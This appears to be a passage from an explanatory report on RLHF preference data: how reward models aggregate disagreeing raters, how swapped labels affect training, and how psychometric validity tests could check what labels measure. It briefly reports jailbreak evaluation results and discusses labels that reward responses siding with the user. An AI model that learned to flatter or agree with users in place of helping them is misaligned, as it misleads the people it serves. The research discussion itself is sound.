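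At the best fit, the pushes described above balance, so the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must put responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The table adds invented values for three possible responses, with 80% of users well off and 20% on low incomes.

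| Response | Value to well-off users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Mentions it briefly | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 50% | 0 |
| Explains it in detail | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | 20% | −0.97 |

The response with the lowest average value gets the highest score. The choice of a well-off student who finds the grant mildly irrelevant counts as much as that of a student who can't afford college without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. The scores do follow that order if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response's value. That might be roughly true of lapses in attention, but not of the grant, which matters far more to one group than to the other.

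Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Using average value also assumes we can compare one person's gains with another's. A developer might defend counting each choice equally for the same reason that elections give everyone one vote, but that would be a decision about fairness and wouldn't measure how much people benefit.

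Borda counts don't always follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which including near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of others.

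Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this method also follows the Borda count when raters' preferences differ.

The question raters are asked can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's data, some labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scoring models on each set and on both together. They then tested the models on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

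| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about which response was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both tests. Its scores don't show whether a response did well because it was helpful or because it was harmless. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response. When they judged responses by the bottom of that range, the model ranked harmful answers higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

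The Borda result describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, where each response's score can be set independently of the others. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually choose among a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. The model therefore has to generalise from people's preferences as well as combine them, and generalising can override individual labels. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can even give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred.

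Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's data scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs in that data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 34% of the labels that the reward model contradicted both before and after training. Some of the contradicted labels may be mistakes that the reward model corrected, while others may reflect tastes that most raters didn't share.

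### How often raters disagree about the same pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in two datasets that had several raters for each pair of responses. They counted a pair as divergent if raters favoured different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

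The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why raters disagreed. The most common reason was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Other disagreements involved formatting or vague prompts. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

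Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than careless labelling. But they inferred the reasons from the responses and didn't ask the raters to label the pairs again. Someone who picked the short necklace answer might pick the long one a week later. The three invented groups show that disagreement between people can look the same whether they have firm tastes or are all unsure.

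Scores from ordinary reward models didn't show which pairs would divide raters. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gap between the two responses' scores was smaller for pairs on which raters had strong opposing preferences. On their measure, 1 means the gaps separate divisive pairs from the rest perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than guessing. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether the researchers trained them on majority verdicts or on every rater's label.

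Using every label should help if raters split evenly on a training pair, because opposing labels cancel out. But the test pairs were new, so a model would have had to predict from the text that people would disagree. Models designed to predict a spread of opinion did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and predicted which response raters preferred about as well as the other models did.

Few datasets allow such comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of slider ratings, no two people rated the same item. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues needed its creators' help to get the individual labels.

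### What raters believe the model can do

Raters who want the same thing can choose differently if they have different beliefs about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater may prefer the short road if they trust the car, or the longer one if they expect it to make driving errors.

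Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −100 if it goes over the edge, while the long road is worth 5. A rater who thinks the chance of falling is 1% should choose the short road, since it is worth 8.9 on average. If another rater thinks the chance is 10%, the short road is worth −1 on average, so they should choose the long one. A reward model that ignores beliefs could wrongly represent their different choices as a difference in how much they value speed.

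Dandekar and colleagues propose a preference formula like Bradley–Terry's that replaces the true value of each of a car's actions with the value a rater expects, given how they think the car will drive afterwards. To test whether these beliefs affect choices, they showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well, showed others a video of it crashing, and showed a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

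After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, each group had 46 people. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed detectably from people who had seen no video.

Judging by what people wrote afterwards, the crash video lowered their opinion of the car. But it may also have made them think more about danger, which would lead them to prefer cautious driving regardless of their opinion of the car. Driving clips also differ from chatbot responses, so the size of any similar effect on preference labels is unknown.

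Similar beliefs could still affect how people compare chatbot responses. Someone who thinks a chatbot can look up live prices is more likely to believe the invented flight price described earlier. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's limits, which would help here. In their simulations, training usually worked best when the labels reflected accurate beliefs about the system being trained.

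### What happens when researchers swap the labels

To see how wrong labels affect training, Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of them. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), both small by current standards. Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one on average. The margin halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information and accuracy fell to chance.

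The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this difference. If 80% of choices favour A over B and 22% of the labels are then swapped at random, A still wins 67% of comparisons. The gap between their scores halves, from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 2$, but A keeps the higher score. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) similarly found that accuracy was fairly robust even with 30% of labels flipped.

Smaller gaps between scores don't necessarily make the chatbot worse. When developers train a language model on the scores, they limit how far it can move from its original behaviour. If every gap shrinks by half, they can get the same result by relaxing that limit. The chatbot gets worse when the gaps shrink unevenly or the order of the responses changes.

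Wu found signs that the order did change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its favourite in 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly moved, so changes from wrong to right must have offset most of the changes from right to wrong. Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses from a language model. The picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. However, Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, which would favour the picks of a model trained the same way.

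Even the smaller model trained on 50% swapped labels tended to score longer responses higher, so its scores weren't random. A reward model can therefore rank responses by a recognisable feature, such as length, without having learned anything from the labels about what people prefer.

Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins did limited damage, but swapping them on the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to what the model learns. This partly fits the loss function, since a correct label on a clear pair changes the model little. But a wrong label on a clear pair should change it the most, so the loss function alone doesn't explain the result.

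These experiments show the effect of reversing a known share of labels, which differs from the effect of raters being unsure. A rater with no preference between two close responses would pick each about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs. Random swaps are also unrealistic, because they affect clear and close pairs equally, while raters seem to change their minds more often about close ones. The original labels already contained errors and unstable choices, so the swaps added to an unknown amount of noise.

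### When averaging works

Random errors partly cancel out over many labels if the errors are independent and raters share a target, so developers don't need every label to be right. If 80% of 1,000 independent choices favour A, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 77.5% to 82.5%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.24 to 1.55. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that, on standard tests, a reward model trained with 25% of its labels corrupted at random stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels.

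But we can't tell from that precision which of the three groups the raters belong to. If 20% of people always prefer B, a million labels will measure that share very accurately but won't change it.

Averaging can also make a shared error worse. Suppose A is accurate and B is wrong but convincing, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing B. A single rater picks A 40% of the time, but a majority of five raters picks it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

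Errors that raters share because of their working conditions could have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work might change what raters reward, perhaps making them prefer more emotionally validating responses. Averaging will reduce such effects if they vary randomly around a stable preference, but if many raters spend months under the same strain, their labels could all shift in one direction. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data on whether it happens.

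Shared conditions can also make a large dataset less informative than it looks. If 100 raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as that of nine independent raters.

More elaborate models relax some of the Bradley–Terry assumptions. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one that gives each rater $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$:

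$$P_u(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_u(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A rater who chooses at random has a reliability near zero and hardly affects the scores. This works well if everyone has the same target and some people are careless. But the model still fits one shared set of scores, so someone who consistently prefers short answers when most raters prefer long ones will also look unreliable, and the model could reduce their influence.

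*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a wrong label vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic than assuming errors are equally likely for every pair. It estimates that chance partly from how strongly the language model being trained favours one response. If the model has picked up a bias that most raters share, the method could treat the few labels that contradict the bias as mistakes.

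A richer model of errors can't make up for information that nobody collected. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three situations. In one, a developer should average away the noise; in another, personalise the responses; and in the third, ask people for more information. They made the pattern of single choices identical in all three. A rule that used only those choices identified the situation little better than chance, even with 512 choices for each question. It became reliable only when the researchers added repeated answers from the same simulated raters and let raters say they had no preference.

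## How to test what a preference label measures

Collecting more labels, or using a better formula to combine them, won't show whether raters picked the more helpful response or the one that matched their own views. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades with anxiety tests, which they can't check against anxiety itself because nobody can observe it directly.

### Testing a measure without a right answer

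Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give pupils both and compare the results. An anxiety test has no such standard, so Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking a set of predictions. A theory of anxiety predicts how anxious people will behave, and test scores should be related to that behaviour and unrelated to other things.

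In an invented example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure ambition, since ambitious students care more about exams. Further results favour anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking, but hardly at all with career aims. The fraternity brothers could be wrong about someone, but ambition would not easily explain all these results.

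A measure can become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched what felt hot. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch and fit physical laws better, so people no longer doubt a thermometer because someone shivers in a warm room. Similarly, researchers could start by checking outsiders' labels against users' own labels without treating the users' labels as definitive.

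If preference labels measure helpfulness, users who receive the preferred response should finish their task more often, and praise for the user shouldn't affect raters' choices when the advice is equally good. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the labels, the measure of task success or the developer's idea of helpfulness. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists, too, rarely follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test measures this way, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

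Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this approach puts too much weight on correlations. They argue that a test is valid for measuring something only if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, if a rater always picks the longer response, and the longer responses in a batch are also more helpful, her labels will correlate with helpfulness even though helpfulness had no effect on them. The correlation would vanish in a batch where the longer responses were padded.

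A label can measure a rater's preference only if the rater has one. A preference formed while reading counts, because it can still cause the click. If a rater has no preference and picks at random, the label doesn't measure one.

Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the process that produces the scores. A developer could do this by editing responses, for example by adding a sentence of praise to one of two identical responses. If raters then choose that response more often, praise affects the labels. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying the process, for example by watching people take the test. If students lose marks on a maths test because they misread the questions, a low score may not mean they are weak at maths.

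### Helpfulness or agreeableness

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that a score depends on both what researchers want to measure and how they measure it. They cite a 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seems far too high. This was presumably a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raised every rating.

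One way to test what a preference label measures is to measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a table. Two measures of the same quality should correlate even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different qualities do (discriminant validity).

Many measures fail to measure what they are meant to. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while a trait's rating and its test score correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

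A developer could build a similar table for preference labels. Suppose it has 200 responses to common requests, such as how to word a complaint to a landlord, and wants to measure their helpfulness and their agreeableness, meaning how far they take the user's side. It uses three methods:

- **Choice:** users compare pairs of responses and say which is more helpful and which agrees with them more. A response's score is the share of comparisons it wins.
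- **Rating:** users rate each response from 1 to 5 for both qualities.
- **Follow-up:** other users each receive one response at random. A week later, they say how useful it turned out to be, then reread it and say how far it took their side.

These six measures give 15 pairwise correlations. For two invented cases, the table shows the five that involve the choice of the more helpful response.

| Correlation of "more helpful" choices with | Case 1: helpfulness | Case 1: agreeableness | Case 2: helpfulness | Case 2: agreeableness |
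|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | – | 0.30 | – | 0.75 |
| Ratings | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Follow-up | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In case 1, the choices match the other two measures of helpfulness much better than they match any measure of agreeableness, which supports reading them as labels of helpfulness. In case 2, the choices hardly predict whether a response turned out to be useful, but they predict how much it sided with the user, even when different users judge this a week later. The users apparently picked responses that agreed with them and labeled those "more helpful".

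A developer who only compared choices with ratings would miss the problem in case 2, because the two correlate fairly well, at 0.55. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between methods is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. Choices and ratings are both immediate reactions to the same text, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability.

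The follow-up is not a perfect standard either, since hindsight ratings also reflect luck. If most users in the sample were in the right, the more helpful responses would often also be the more agreeable ones, and the developer couldn't use the table to tell helpfulness from agreeableness. The developer would need to include cases where the user was wrong.

A table like this can also expose a bad measure before anyone relies on it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two software tools that infer psychological profiles from what people write. The tools' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average, and never above 0.12. According to the paper, correlations between different traits were just as low, so neither tool systematically confused one trait with another. But the tools fail a more basic test, which is that two measures of the same trait should agree, so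 at least one of them measures these traits poorly.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a related test of whether people who had said beforehand that they valued a quality, such as creativity, also rewarded it more in PRISM's slider ratings.

The answer depended on how they measured the quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and found no detectable effect of people's priorities on their ratings (an average coefficient of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08). When they instead used other participants' opinions of how well each model did on the quality, the average coefficient rose to 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. The text features were probably poor measures of the qualities, but someone who saw only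 the first result might have concluded that people don't know what they want. Even the larger effect was small, at roughly one point on a 100-point scale.

Length was a much better predictor of ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. When different models answered the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, with other features held equal. When participants compared two responses from the same model, the difference was only 1.8 points. Some of the 5.6-point difference may reflect other differences between the models' responses, so attributing all of it to length could be the kind of mistake Borsboom and colleagues warn about.

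### How noise hides a real relationship

A low correlation between two measures doesn't prove that they measure different things, because random error in either one lowers it. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, derive the relationship, which Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that two error-free measures would have, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the measures. Suppose that what raters want and what users want correlate at 0.8, the raters' labels have a reliability of 0.5 and the users' labels 0.6. The observed correlation will be about

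$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.44$$

Even if raters and users wanted exactly the same things, noise would limit the correlation to 0.55. Most of the gap between 0.44 and a perfect correlation therefore came from noise, so the 0.44 alone can make raters look like worse stand-ins for users than they were.

These reliabilities are realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's rating of a model's output had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. Some reliabilities are far lower. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers whose ratings, averaged by occupation, had an estimated reliability of 0.093. Even an error-free measure of what the workers were rating would be expected to correlate with those averages at only about 0.30. Because the reliability estimate was so uncertain,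 this limit could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.996. If a model judge disagrees with an average that reliable, inconsistency among the raters can't be the main reason.

We can apply the formula to the gaming sessions described earlier, where players' and observers' ratings of valence correlated at 0.41. Observers who rated clips twice agreed with themselves at 0.80. If we treat that as their reliability, the players' own ratings would need a reliability of only about 0.21 for noise alone to explain why the correlation fell short of 1. Players would have to report their own feelings very inconsistently for that to be true, so the observers probably missed some of what the players felt.

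Spearman used the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. Ratings of brothers' mental traits correlated at 0.52, which he corrected to 0.81. If the reliabilities are underestimated, the corrected correlation will be too high. For example, an observed correlation of 0.44 becomes 0.80 with estimated reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, but should be 0.59 if the real values are 0.7 and 0.8. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem with short questionnaires.

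Researchers also have to decide what counts as noise. If they estimate reliability from agreement between raters, the correction treats differences in taste as errors and removes them. If they estimate it from one person's repeated answers, differences in taste remain. Correcting a correlation also doesn't improve the measures themselves (Schumacker, *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*), so a developer's labels stay as noisy as they were.

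### What different checks can reveal

A developer can't run a large validity study for every batch of labels, but some smaller checks are practical.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same comparison later | Choices that change between occasions | A steady misreading of the question |
| Reword the question or prompt | Choices that depend on wording | Which wording gives the better answer |
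| Offer "no preference" | Comparisons where raters would rather not choose | Whether they had no preference or wanted to save effort |
| Interview raters | Different understandings of "helpful" | Influences that raters don't notice |
| Compare how groups use a question | A question that means something different to one group | A misreading that all groups share |

Repeating and rewording items both test whether raters answer consistently. Many of these proposals arose because raters' answers can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. They suggest repeating only a small share of items to save money. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much checking is enough, or whether dropping inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

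Consistency checks will not catch a rater who consistently answers the wrong question. Suppose a rater takes "Which is more helpful?" to mean "Which agrees with me?" She would pick the same response if asked again next week, or if the two responses swapped places on the screen. Her labels would look better on these checks than those of a careful rater who finds close comparisons difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

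A "no preference" option can reveal indifference that a forced choice might hide, but people differ in how readily they use such options. Cronbach and Meehl describe a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on people's tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. Some raters may similarly avoid committing themselves. Such options can still be informative. PRISM participants could answer "not applicable" when rating how well a response reflected their values, and according to Chen and colleagues, they did so in 21% of the conversations where they had chosen the topic freely. If the survey had required a number, those answers would have been indistinguishable from other ratings.

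Interviews are the most direct way to learn how raters understand a question. A researcher could ask raters to think aloud while choosing, or to explain in their own words what "helpful" means. This would reveal if a rater looks for agreement with her own views, provided she knows she does it. But people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered, and having to give reasons can change the choice.

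Raters have some insight into what they reward. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. Their general priorities, such as valuing creativity over factuality, didn't predict this. Raters may therefore be better at describing a specific complaint than at ranking abstract qualities.

Researchers test whether groups use a question differently by comparing people from each group who answer related questions similarly. For example, nurses and programmers might give the same responses similar marks for accuracy, clarity and completeness. If the nurses consistently call the warmer responses more helpful and the programmers don't, "helpful" may mean something different to each group. But the nurses might also understand the word in the same way and value warmth more. The test can't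 distinguish between these explanations, so it works best alongside interviews.

Edited pairs can catch some of what these checks miss. If a developer adds flattery to one of two identical responses and a rater keeps choosing the flattering one, her consistency is evidence against her labels. But the developer has to suspect flattery already, and an edit often changes more than one thing, as when added praise also makes a response longer and warmer.

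### Asking for labels in other ways

Coyne hasn't tested the idea of collecting separate labels for different aspects of a response, but raters for some datasets already answer several questions about each response. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes how HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

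Raters may not answer separate questions independently, because their overall impression can influence each answer. When Müller and colleagues had workers rate film conversations on 18 qualities, only five, including humanness and novelty, stood apart from the overall impression. Because of this halo effect, the researchers recommend asking fewer questions.

Müller and colleagues used only ratings, so by Campbell and Fiske's argument they can't tell a halo effect from a real connection. People may well trust a recommender more because its suggestions are good. Giving each question to different raters would help separate the two, since one person's overall impression could no longer affect every answer.

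Written rubrics tell raters what each score means. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reproduces several from existing datasets. In one, a response scores 0 for helpfulness if it "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted". That wording rules out some readings of "helpful", but an outsider still has to guess what the user wanted. A harm scale from another dataset combines the severity of the harm, how many people it affects and whether it breaks the law. Raters who weigh these differently could follow the rubric and still disagree about a minor offence that affects thousands of people.

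Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between raters in the experiment on hateful posts described earlier. To find out whether a rubric also improves validity, a developer would need to compare labels made with and without it against a separate measure, such as users' own choices or an expert's fact-check.

Raters who discuss a comparison can correct one another's mistakes, such as when one of them knows that a web link is fake. But a confident rater can also talk the others into a mistake, and five matching labels then provide little more evidence than one. Developers could record each rater's private choice before and after the discussion and check both against the same outside standard. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, the discussion has only made the raters conform.

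Another approach is to model each rater separately, which helps with some problems, such as differences in strictness. In Müller and colleagues' study, the estimated reliability of one worker's accuracy rating was 0.30 with an adjustment for strictness and zero without it. The adjustment matters less for pairwise choices, because a strict rater is strict with both responses.

Learning someone's tastes is harder. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between PRISM participants, especially in how much they favored longer responses. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's tastes well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what everyone liked improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, a follow-up that recruited 530 of the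 participants again two years later and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own preferences.

Some researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on what raters report. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) proposes training models with rewards based on people's gaze. But a rater may look at a sentence for a long time out of interest or confusion, or to check a fact. To decide which, researchers would have to compare gaze with people's choices or reports, so gaze can't be an independent standard for judging those choices or reports. Bodily measures of emotion have the same limitation.

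Eye-tracking could help show which parts of a response raters read before choosing. If a rater chose a response with a serious error in its last paragraph but never looked at that paragraph, the error can't have affected the choice. The label would then be poor evidence that the rater tolerates errors. Eye-tracking wouldn't show why a rater who did read the paragraph chose the response anyway.

### Replacing people with model judges

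Using a language model as the judge makes labels cheaper and can remove the effects of fatigue and boredom, but developers still have to establish what the model's labels measure. They usually do this by comparing the model's labels with people's labels, whose validity is also in question. Müller and colleagues recommend treating a model judge as another rater whose labels need checking.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) shows how this can leave researchers stuck. A person and a model judge both scored 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained code as a piece of software had produced it and the same code after a language model had tidied it. The two judges ranked the samples similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the tidied version. But the gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large in the model judge's scores as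 in the person's, though the exact size of this difference is uncertain with only one person and 20 pairs. At least one judge was wrong about the untidied code, and nobody could say which because, in the paper's words, "neither instrument is validated".

A gap like this would matter even though both judges prefer the same version. A developer can choose between the versions knowing only which one is preferred, but needs to know how large the improvement is to decide whether it is worth its cost.

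Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence if they share biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard for this reason, and didn't let judges rate models from their own provider. Two language models are similar methods in Campbell and Fiske's terms, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

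Comparing model judges with people can mislead too, because noisier human ratings correlate less with any other measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges matched human ratings better for qualities on which people agreed with one another, such as completeness, and inferred that models and people find the same qualities difficult to judge. Spearman's formula predicts the same pattern even if the models judged every quality equally well.
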